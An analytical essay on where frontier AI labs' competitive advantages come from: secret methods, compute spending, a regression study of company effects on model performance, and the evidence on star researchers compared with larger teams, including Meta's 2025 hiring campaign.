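Amodei seems to agree. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, Stripe co-founder John Collison asked him about the remark. Amodei replied that some secrets are like that, but the field increasingly depends on know-how and the ability to build complex objects. He said other people tend to discover simple ideas, such as a change to one element of the transformer, or hear of them before long. He thought a lab could better protect things that are very hard to engineer or "just kind of a pain to do".

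The two statements are compatible, since a few lines of code could save a lab $100 million one year and be common knowledge the next. Each statement also suited Amodei's purpose at the time. In March he wanted the government to take theft seriously, and in August he was explaining how his company could keep a commercial lead.

### Why know-how is harder to copy

Amodei described this know-how as collective, which is probably the main reason it leaks slowly. On a large training run, one engineer may know how to restart the job after a chip fails, while another remembers why the team chose an unusual value for some setting. A rival that hires one of them gets only part of the know-how it needs, and may not have the systems that part applies to. Moonshot's version of Muon for many chips was useful partly because the company published the code. Other labs would have had to solve the same engineering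 problems again if they had only the equation.

In the same conversation, Amodei explained why customers don't treat AI models as interchangeable by saying that you can't tell one chef to make a cake exactly as another makes it. The comparison also applies to training recipes. A lab that has another lab's list of ingredients might still get a different result and not know why.

A group that leaves together can take collective know-how with it, though. Amodei's own company is an example. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and that a group of his colleagues there became his co-founders. By his account, they had a first version of Claude shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and held it back for roughly six months. So they built a comparable system at a new company in less than two years. Models were simpler then, and a group of that size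 leaving a frontier lab today might take a smaller share of what the lab knows.

Anthropic takes precautions against this. Amodei told the Cheeky Pint podcast that the company gives people secret information only if they need it, as intelligence agencies do, and that keeping staff is one of its most important protections. He claimed the highest retention rate of any AI company but gave no figures. However, if new methods come from combining existing ones, as Ogburn argued, secrecy inside a company will cause researchers to miss some combinations because they can't see each other's results.

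### Failed experiments and data

Failures may account for most of what a lab learns from its experiments. Suppose there are 20 plausible ideas, two of them work at scale, and each costs $5 million to test. A lab that tries them in random order will need 14 tests on average to find both, at a cost of $70 million. If it already knew ten of the ideas that fail, it would need only seven or eight tests. The list of ten failures would be worth more than $30 million.

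A rival cannot reconstruct a lab's list of failed experiments from its finished model, because the model contains only what the lab decided to keep. Labs publish few of their failures, and DeepSeek's R1 report was unusual in including some. An employee who moves to a rival can say that an idea didn't work, but often not under what conditions it failed.

Those conditions matter because recorded failures can become outdated. Plain Muon lost much of its advantage in longer runs until Moonshot added weight decay. A lab that had tested it at scale in late 2024 might have recorded it as a failure and then ignored it, while a newcomer without that record would have tried it. Nobody outside the labs seems to have measured what these records are worth, and the case for them rests mostly on reasoning like this.

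Some data is easier to keep exclusive than other data. Much of the text for pre-training comes from the public web, so rivals start with similar material and differ mainly in how they filter and rewrite it. Moonshot described how it rewrote its texts but didn't release them, and another lab could make its own set for the price of the computation. Environments for reinforcement learning, which consist of tasks and a way to score attempts at them, take more work. A good one for mathematics needs little beyond problems with known answers, but one for running a company's accounts needs realistic files, software and a way to tell good work from bad. Rivals can't download these environments, but they can commission similar ones from contractors who work for several labs, or distil a model that was trained in them.

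The most exclusive data may be records of how people use a lab's products, which show what customers ask for and where the model fails. A rival without customers has no such records. But privacy rules and contracts with businesses limit how much of this data a lab can use in training, so having many customers doesn't guarantee a large training set.

### Compute as a private advantage

Compute is the one advantage a lab can describe publicly without losing any of it, because knowing exactly which chips the lab uses doesn't help a rival get them.

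Any company may buy or rent chips, but few can afford enough of them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. SpaceXAI also develops the Grok models, so Anthropic is renting chips from a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

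Money may not be enough for a newcomer. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he expects AI to settle into an industry of "three, maybe four" companies, as cloud computing has. Somebody who puts $100 billion into a new entrant is also betting that it can do everything else difficult that the existing companies do. If the bet succeeds, the extra competition lowers everyone's profits. This is an incumbent's view of its own industry, but it explains why lacking either compute or know-how makes the other harder to get. Investors hesitate to buy chips for a team that has never used so many, and the team can't learn to use that many until it has them.

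This advantage can persist even as costs fall. Amodei estimated in March 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold each year, but he said companies' spending on training was growing about tenfold a year because a better model was worth more. Suppose that an adequate model once cost a billion dollars and now costs ten million. A company with a billion dollars can use the cheaper methods too, and ends up with a much better model. Amodei used this to argue for restricting chip exports to China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that policy.

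Extra compute helps a company less when it is already rich. Amodei gave Patel a hypothetical example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on research and training. Moving another $20 billion to research would give the company only 1.4 times as much compute for that work. He thought the money might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

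### How to measure a company's "secret sauce"

To put a value on everything a company does other than buying chips, one has to remove the effect of the chips. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to do this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with an estimate of each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to physics. Then they fitted this equation:

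ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, and represents progress shared by all developers. The term ν depends only on the developer, and ε is the remainder specific to each model.

The left side of the equation is the log-odds of the score, which stretches the scale near the top, where gains are harder. Going from 50% to 60% counts as the same improvement as going from 90% to 93%. The estimate of β was 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 50% to 69%.

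A period or developer effect can then be converted into a compute factor. Multiplying compute by M adds β·log₁₀(M) to the log-odds, so an effect of size δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by:

M = 10^(δ/β)

Shared progress between the first period (late 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025) had an effect of 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as in the last. The effect for the middle period was 0.702, which would mean that none of this progress came after the first half of 2024. The difference between the two effects is well within the margin of error, but the result is still a reason not to read the 7.5 as a steady annual rate.

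For developers, the comparison group is a collection of small companies and other small developers. Microsoft's effect was 1.407. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.783, for a compute factor of about 60. The same conversion for all ten major developers gives these figures:

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1.412 | 0.070 | about 60 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | about 60 |
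| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

Most people would rank AI labs in a different order, but a high place in this table means that a lab's models scored well for their compute, not that they were the best models. NVIDIA and Microsoft were known in this period for small models that did well for their size, and Mertens and colleagues found weak signs that developers of smaller models were more efficient in general.

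### How much of the variation each factor explains

The study also divides the differences in score between models among factors such as compute and company. Big companies tend to have big models, so both factors can explain some of the same variation. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the differences, company alone 30%, and the two together 50%. Compute would get 40 points if counted first but only 20 if counted second. The study uses the Shapley method, which averages over every possible order and here would give compute 30 points and company 20.

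Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Depending on the sample, shared progress explained 3 to 10% and company effects 14 to 34%. The paper's introduction gives 14 to 18% for company effects, so the higher figures presumably come from the small samples. The remaining variation, which is specific to individual models, was 47% in the full sample and 36% among major developers. When the study split those 122 models into halves by compute, the remainder was 39% for the larger models and 32% for the smaller ones.

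That remainder is large even within a single company. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Two models with the same compute, release period and developer could score 65% and 35%. Some of the spread comes from specialised models, since a developer that trains a model for programming won't mind if it does badly at law. Errors in the compute figures add to it. But if know-how gave a lab dependable control over the result, you would expect less variation. Either much of the know-how concerns particular models, or labs are still often unsure what a training run will produce.

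### The best models of each period

The study's most striking result is that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of a frontier model's performance. The study compares the highest-scoring model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with that of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, estimated training compute rose about 5,000-fold, and compute's share of the top model's performance rose from 77% to 88%. The second column of figures below gives the results without GPT-4.5 and 15 other models whose compute estimates come from the same outside source. With those models excluded, DeepSeek-V3 is the highest-scoring model of the last period.

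| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |

In the first comparison, compute accounts for more than the entire gain of 2.5, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta accounts for very little. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

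Below the frontier, their findings are different. The first model in their data to score above 15% was Google's Flan-UL2, which used about 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the data, NVIDIA's Minitron 4B could pass that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Company effects and shared progress contributed about equally to that reduction. Including the small developers, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold. On this evidence, a company's private methods mostly help it match older models with less compute.

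### Growth over time and gaps between rivals

Compute can explain nearly all of the growth in scores without explaining who is ahead. Suppose two labs have equal compute and each increases it 1,000-fold over three years, but one has a better recipe and always scores as well as the other would with four times the compute. With β at 0.789, the added compute raises each lab's log-odds by 2.4, which is all of the improvement either makes. The gap between them stays at 0.475 and comes entirely from the better recipe. If the weaker lab finishes at 80%, the stronger one finishes at about 87%.

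Rivals with similar budgets would struggle to create a gap that size through compute alone. The 1.4-fold increase in research compute from Amodei's example would take a model from 80% to only about 82%. The finding that compute drives the frontier is therefore good evidence that a lab without chips will fall behind, but little evidence that methods make no difference among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have chips.

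The company effects are the relevant numbers for that question, but in the full sample they are too imprecise to answer it. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically distinguishable from the small developers' level. Treating β as exact gives a rough 95% range of 0.2 to about 550 for OpenAI's compute factor, so OpenAI could be anywhere from much less efficient than a small developer to vastly more efficient.

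The range is probably this wide because OpenAI's models are much bigger than those of the comparison group. If β were lower by 0.1, which is well within its margin of error, the estimated contribution of compute would fall by 0.3 for a model 1,000 times the size of the comparison group's, and the estimated contribution of OpenAI's methods would rise by 0.3. Microsoft's small models are closer in size to the comparison group, so the exact value of β matters less for them.

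A separate regression on the 61 larger models from major developers avoids some of this problem, and it gives more support to the view that frontier labs have private advantages. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have the three largest effects in this regression. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is equivalent to less than twice the compute, but OpenAI gets about four times as much from its compute as Google or DeepSeek, an advantage that would be well worth keeping secret.

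It would be easy to make too much of these numbers, though.

NVIDIA had the largest effect in the full sample, but here it apparently serves as the reference and comes last, far behind the others. Taken literally, the conversion formula would make OpenAI almost 700,000 times as efficient as NVIDIA, which is implausible. The study also doesn't test whether the differences between the other companies are statistically significant.

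### Doubts about the data, and the replies

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how much compute they use, so for large closed models the study relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which it acknowledges are very uncertain. An error in those estimates directly changes the company effects the study calculates. If OpenAI used four times as much compute as estimated, its fourfold advantage over Google would disappear, and if it used a quarter as much, the advantage would be sixteenfold.

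GPT-4.5 shows the same weakness. Its large negative model effect implies that it was more than 40 times less efficient, by its developer's standards, than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. GPT-4.5 may have used its compute poorly, but a compute estimate that was much too high would produce the same result. If OpenAI used a tenth of the estimated amount, compute's contribution to the gain at the frontier would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1.

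Mertens and colleagues reply by repeating the analysis without the 16 models that depend on the website. Compute remains the largest contributor, but its contribution is smaller, as the DeepSeek-V3 comparison shows. The published figures for that comparison are also inconsistent: the four contributions add up to 1.2, the scores imply a change of 1.8, and the paper's table gives the total as 2.5. More fundamentally, the check removes most of the closed frontier models, so it can't show whether the companies behind them have a private advantage.

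A company effect can also include things that are neither secret nor especially efficient. The study's definition of "secret sauce" includes teacher models, the larger models from which a developer distils smaller ones. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. That training took about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 4.2 billion parameters × 94 billion tokens). This is almost exactly the study's figure, which therefore seems to exclude the compute used to train the original model. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times what Flan-UL2 needed. Not all of that should count towards Minitron, because NVIDIA also used the original for other purposes. But much of this fiftyfold saving was possible only because NVIDIA had already trained a bigger model,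 and the method is not secret, since NVIDIA published it.

Microsoft's small Phi models raise the same problem, because they learned partly from text written by OpenAI's models. Small developers' models may cause the opposite error. In the study's main source, 770 of the entries are built on only 211 base models, because many entries are adapted versions of somebody else's model. If a small developer adapted a Llama model, some of Meta's skill may have been counted in the comparison group, which would make Meta's own advantage look smaller.

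Developers can also prepare a model for a particular test. MMLU-Pro came out in mid-2024, so nobody could have aimed earlier models at it directly, but its predecessor, MMLU, had been a standard target for years. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of difficult mathematics problems, MATH Level 5. Compute was again the main factor at the frontier, though its share fell slightly, from 75% to 73%. Company effects mattered somewhat more, and the spread between a developer's own models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. That would be less of a skill if it improved the models only on this test and not at mathematics in general.

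The company effects and the variance shares changed little in several other checks on the form of the equation. The authors tried a different shape for the curve that links compute to scores. They replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth monthly trend, in case a company's release schedule had distorted its effect. They also added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of major developers.

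They also looked for signs that compute had become more productive over time, as it would if new methods helped large models most. The estimates suggested that it had, but were not statistically significant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reached a firmer conclusion from experiments and extrapolation: most efficiency gains grow with scale and so favour developers with more compute. If that is right, the equation counts some of the benefit of good methods as a benefit of compute, because only the largest labs could get the full benefit of those methods.

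The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its data do not cover the compute a model uses while it answers. With them added back, the variance shares did not change, but progress at the frontier depended less on training compute. This matters more now than when the sample ended in March 2025, because reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training and is also the part in which labs share the least data.

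Finally, the equation gives each company a single effect for the two and a half years, because there were too few models to estimate how it changed. If a lab found a valuable trick in 2023 and other labs were using it by 2024, the trick would not produce a lasting company effect. Its benefit would appear in the differences between individual models that the equation leaves unexplained. The 41-fold spread may therefore include the effects of some of Amodei's $100 million secrets, along with those of specialised models, bad runs and errors in the compute estimates.

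## A few top researchers or many contributors

A lab that wants more secrets like these could pay a fortune for a few celebrated researchers, or hire hundreds of less famous ones and buy them chips. The better choice depends partly on whether progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones.

### Which methods made training cheaper

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT investigated which methods were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, the normalisation that keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range,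 and the encoding of each word's position in the text.

Most of the changes had a compute factor below 1.5. Normalisation and the optimizer had higher factors, but neither reached 2. The common schedules for adjusting the learning rate during training worked almost equally well.

Small improvements could still produce a large gain if they multiplied, since ten improvements of 1.5 times each would make training 58 times as efficient. But the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested overlapped. Their separate factors, including the one for switching to the transformer from an older type of network, multiply to 21.7, but the gain was only 7.9 when the team measured the changes together. Presumably some of the changes fix the same problem, so a model that already has one benefits less from the next. Even after adding other people's estimates for methods it had not tested, the team could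 explain less than a hundredfold gain at this scale.

They found most of the rest by changing the scale. The older network was the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the largest transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

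The reason is that the two networks improve at different rates. Each has a floor below which its loss cannot fall. Above the floor, the LSTM's loss falls with compute C as a·C^(−α), and the transformer's as b·C^(−β). Setting the two equal gives the transformer's compute factor at any scale:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, C drops out and the factor is constant. The team found roughly this when it compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017. If β is larger, the factor grows with compute. With made-up exponents of 0.07 for the LSTM and 0.09 for the transformer, it would multiply by about 1.7 for every tenfold increase in compute.

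The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI's measurements suggested using most of any additional compute for a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction instead of measuring it. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but DeepMind's has a growing advantage as models get larger.

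The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they considered a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The shares in this table are on a logarithmic scale because compute factors multiply.

| Change | Compute factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

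So two changes account for 88% of the gain the team could explain, and one of them accounts for most of that. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate.

There is some reason to doubt the 352 figure. It extrapolates a trend from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to far larger compute budgets, and a small error in the slope changes the result a great deal. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers.

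The study also leaves out much of the work that large teams do. It includes no experiments on training data, although Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Collecting and filtering text is work in which many people each make a modest contribution. Measuring gains in FLOP also misses methods that keep a huge training run stable, such as Moonshot's QK-Clip, and software that makes the same arithmetic run faster. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Its evidence that gains are concentrated is therefore good for network design but considerably weaker for AI progress as a whole.

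### Why a big idea need not have an irreplaceable author

A few ideas can account for most of the progress in a field without a few people being responsible for it, as Chinchilla shows. Later researchers traced OpenAI's original error to fairly mundane causes. OpenAI had used small models, left some of their parameters out of the count, and kept the warm-up period at the start of training the same length for every run. Any group with enough compute and patience to repeat the measurements could have caught the mistake, even without an exceptional researcher. DeepMind's paper had 22 authors. The correction was valuable because labs were about to spend enormous sums on training.

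The transformer is a better candidate, since nobody else is known to have developed it independently. But its compute factor of 352 is measured against a plain LSTM of a kind that was available in 2012. If Google's team had never published, other researchers would have kept improving their convolutional and recurrent networks, and some of them might have used attention more widely. The field would have gone without the transformer's advantage over whatever they came up with until someone found something as good, and that advantage could be much smaller than a factor of 352.

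How much one researcher matters depends on how many others are searching for the same idea and how good they are. Suppose 20 equally able researchers are searching, each has a constant chance of finding the idea in any given month, and the group's expected time to find it is two years. Without one of them, the expected time rises by only five or six weeks. Now suppose one of the 20 is ten times as likely as each of the others to find it in any given month, and the group's expected time is still two years. Losing that person would add just over a year. In hindsight, nobody could tell from the idea alone which kind of group had produced it. Even in the second group, someone other than the strongest researcher would make the discovery about two times in three.

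The reverse inference fails too. If progress came from 500 small improvements, one unusually productive engineer might still be behind 50 of them.

### What citations can say about stars

Scientific output is very uneven. Alfred Lotka counted scientists' publications in 1926 and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there would be about 25 with two and one with ten.

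The people with one paper each might still matter a great deal in total. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that science advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this idea by looking at whose work physicists cited. If average scientists laid the foundations, later papers should cite them often. The Coles found that a relatively small number of physicists had produced most of the work that others built on, and that even papers of minor importance drew disproportionately on eminent scientists.

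Later researchers named the opposite view after Isaac Newton, who said he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) compared highly cited papers with moderately cited ones across the sciences. In every field, the highly cited papers were more likely to cite work that was itself highly cited. The three researchers took this as support for the Newton view over Ortega's.

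Citations are a doubtful measure of who contributed, though. Scientists often cite a famous paper because everyone else does. In *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, Hoerman and Nowicke (1995) studied the debate about the Ortega hypothesis itself and followed mistakes in references to the Coles' work from one article to the next, which suggested that some authors had copied the reference without looking at the original. Citations also miss important work in AI, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, or running a failed experiment that saves a colleague six months. And a citation credits whoever published an idea, even if several other people would soon have published it.

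### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The ideal test of what star researchers contribute would be to remove some at random and see what changed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) came close in *Superstar Extinction* by studying sudden deaths. They listed 10,349 elite life scientists, roughly the top 5% of the profession by funding, citations, patents, prizes and similar criteria. Of these, 112 had died unexpectedly while still active in research, at an average age of 57.

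The 112 stars who died had each worked with an average of 47 coauthors on the faculty of American medical schools. The researchers matched each coauthor with a similar scientist who had worked with a surviving star and whose publications had followed much the same path until the death. Because scientists' output rises and falls with age anyway, they compared how the two groups' output changed afterward.

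The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. If the 47 coauthors were equally productive, that would equal losing the output of two to four of them, in addition to the star's own.

Coauthors' output fell more if they had worked on topics close to the star's, or if the star's work had been highly cited. The drop was no larger when the star had been well connected to the main American funding agency. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, rather than money or influence.

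This is decent evidence that stars make the people around them better. But a 5 to 8% decline is smaller than you would expect if the field depended on them, and the study provides little evidence about the very best researchers, because its stars came from a group of more than 10,000.

A later study suggests that leading scientists also hold other people back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. This time the researchers used software that groups papers by subject, so they could include scientists who had never worked with the star. They again compared each field with similar ones whose stars were still alive.

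After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published markedly more. These newcomers tended to come from other fields and drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been unwilling to challenge the star, who had apparently not used control of money or journals to keep them out. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's former collaborators were a close group, or controlled funding and journals.

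The two results are compatible, because a star can make 47 colleagues more productive and still leave the field with fewer new ideas from elsewhere. The second effect might be stronger in an AI lab than in biology, because researchers with a new approach need a share of the lab's chips as well as the courage to disagree. A senior researcher who believes strongly in one approach can unintentionally leave little compute for another. This is my extrapolation from biology, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI labs.

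Azoulay and his colleagues warn against applying the later study to fields organised differently from the life sciences, particularly those where a few huge teams share very expensive equipment. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Also, a researcher who leaves an AI lab usually joins a competitor, so their ideas stay in the field even though the lab loses them.

### Research taste

When people in AI explain why some researchers are worth so much, they often cite research taste, the ability to judge which experiments deserve scarce compute.

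Suppose a lab has 50 ideas, two of which work at scale, and can run only five large tests. If it picks ideas at random, it has a 19% chance of finding at least one that works. If a researcher can first narrow the list to 15 without losing either good idea, the chance rises to 57%. The lab would need about 17 tests to do as well by picking at random from all 50, so the researcher's judgement helps as much as more than tripling the number of large tests.

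Small experiments are a poor substitute for this judgement if the best ideas look ordinary at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might improve a large model even though they make a small one worse. A lab that dropped every method that failed in small experiments would miss them.

Ilya Sutskever, whose reputation for research taste is as good as anyone's, told Patel that his taste is partly aesthetic. He looks for ideas that are simple and beautiful and that draw correctly on how the brain works. The more of these qualities an idea has, the more confident he is that something like it must work. He needs that confidence because an experiment can fail because of a bug even when the idea is right, and someone has to decide whether to keep debugging or give up.

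The same confidence also keeps people working on ideas that are wrong, and we hear much less from those people. Some good records must be due to luck. If 1,000 researchers each make three big bets with a 10% chance of success, on average one of them will win all three. Sutskever's record, which runs from AlexNet to GPT-3, is harder to explain by luck. But he also had excellent colleagues at well-funded labs, and his coauthors on those papers deserve some of the credit.

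Sutskever doesn't claim that taste can replace having many researchers. When Patel asked what would happen if there were many copies of him, Sutskever predicted diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently.

### How much compute a new idea needs

Labs do not trust any researcher's judgment enough to skip testing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which had disclosed their spending when they went public. They estimated the cost of training each company's released models and subtracted it from the company's total for research and development.

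| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Zhipu AI (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, generating training data, and training models that the company never released. The estimates are also rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, and OpenAI's total comes from press reports about documents for investors, which Epoch AI says included projections for the last months of the year. Still, all three companies seem to spend several times as much on working out how to train models as on training the ones they release.

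Sutskever argued to Patel that a small lab led by a top researcher can compete despite this. Larger rivals have far more than the $3 billion behind his company, Safe Superintelligence, but they spend much of it on serving customers, and much of their research goes into product features. The rest is divided among many projects. He said a lab trying a really different idea doesn't need the largest possible scale to prove that it works. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

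If Safe Superintelligence spent its $3 billion evenly over three years, all of it on chips at $2 an hour, it could run about 57,000 of NVIDIA's H100s around the clock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving customers. That leaves roughly 870,000 for research, about 15 times as many as Safe Superintelligence could run. Sutskever is right that serving customers narrows the gap, but only by about half.

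But if OpenAI divides those chips among 15 equally large projects, each project gets about as much compute as Safe Superintelligence could give to one. Running at a third of their top speed, 57,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, about 16 times what Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. Salaries and other costs would leave Safe Superintelligence with less compute than this, but it could clearly test one or two ideas at a realistic size.

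Patel's better objection was that if Safe Superintelligence has 50 ideas, it may not know which is the next transformer, because it can't test them all at scale. OpenAI can test many more. The small lab's case therefore depends on its founder, Sutskever, having research taste as good as people say. He also accepts that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same general approach.

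### Meta's hiring campaign

In 2025 Meta ran what amounted to a poorly controlled experiment on the value of top researchers. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed people that April. A version tuned for conversation came second on LMArena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, but the version Meta released publicly ranked about 32nd.

Two months later Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the group's chief scientist. Meta also recruited researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. It tried to buy Safe Superintelligence while that company was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever told Patel that he refused the offer and that his co-founder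 was the only person who left for Meta.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's managers called that claim misleading. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, had accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years.

Salaries like these don't prove that the researchers are irreplaceable. $250 million over four years is $62.5 million a year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute in 2025 at about $9 billion. A lab with that budget would recover the salary if the researcher made its use of compute about 0.7% more productive. As budgets grow, the same small advantage in skill becomes worth far more money.

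Muse Spark, the first model from the new group, came out in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring campaign began. It was a clear improvement on Llama 4 but did not take the overall lead from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Around the same time, Epoch AI still treated the result of the campaign as an open question.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new staff. Every leading lab's models got better that year, and Meta would have had another year of published research to draw on whomever it employed. The recruits also brought knowledge of their former labs' methods as well as talent, and a mediocre engineer who knew OpenAI's methods might have helped too. Meanwhile, Meta was reorganising. It cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams in October 2025, and Yann LeCun, its best-known scientist, left to start his own company.

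The new group also had a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that it was using the equivalent of about 996,000 H100s in December 2025 (plausible range 606,000 to 1.6 million), not far below its estimate of 1.19 million for Anthropic. A lab with that many chips ought to produce a good model, but Meta was already one of the largest buyers of AI chips when it made Llama 4, so chips alone had not been enough. The missing part may have been exceptional people, but it may equally have been better management or know-how that any experienced team from a leading lab could have supplied.

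OpenAI lost Sutskever, its chief scientist, in May 2024, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that September, along with several other senior researchers. It announced o1 in the same month that Murati left and has remained one of the leading labs since. This counts against the view that a lab's position depends on a few famous individuals, but it isn't conclusive. Some of the work behind o1 began before Sutskever left, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which could have hidden the effect of losing a lot of talent.

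### Start-ups built around a leading researcher

Sutskever and Murati both later founded companies, which allows a more direct test of the theory about exceptional people. If a few researchers have ideas that large labs lack, a start-up built around one of them should sometimes beat those labs with far less compute.

Safe Superintelligence had released no model or product when Sutskever spoke to Patel in November 2025. He said that the company had made "quite good progress" over the previous year. It studies why AI models generalise so much worse than people do, but he declined to explain his ideas, saying that companies no longer discuss such things freely. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the secrecy protects good ideas or hides weak ones. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to take between 5 and 20 years, so a few years without public results would not show that he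 was wrong.

Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, raised about $2 billion in 2025 and has been more open. It has published research, including work on why a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its settings should prevent this. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt open-weight models without managing the chips themselves. This is useful work by capable people, but it improves existing methods and is not evidence of a breakthrough the large labs had missed.

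Thinking Machines also had trouble keeping its founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A start-up whose main asset is a few people can lose much of it in a week. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates covered five of the top frontier developers, and neither start-up was among them.

Even if Sutskever's idea works, he doesn't expect his company to have it to itself for long. He told Patel that in the past, when one company made an advance, the others scrambled to produce something similar and then competed on price. He thinks this will happen again.

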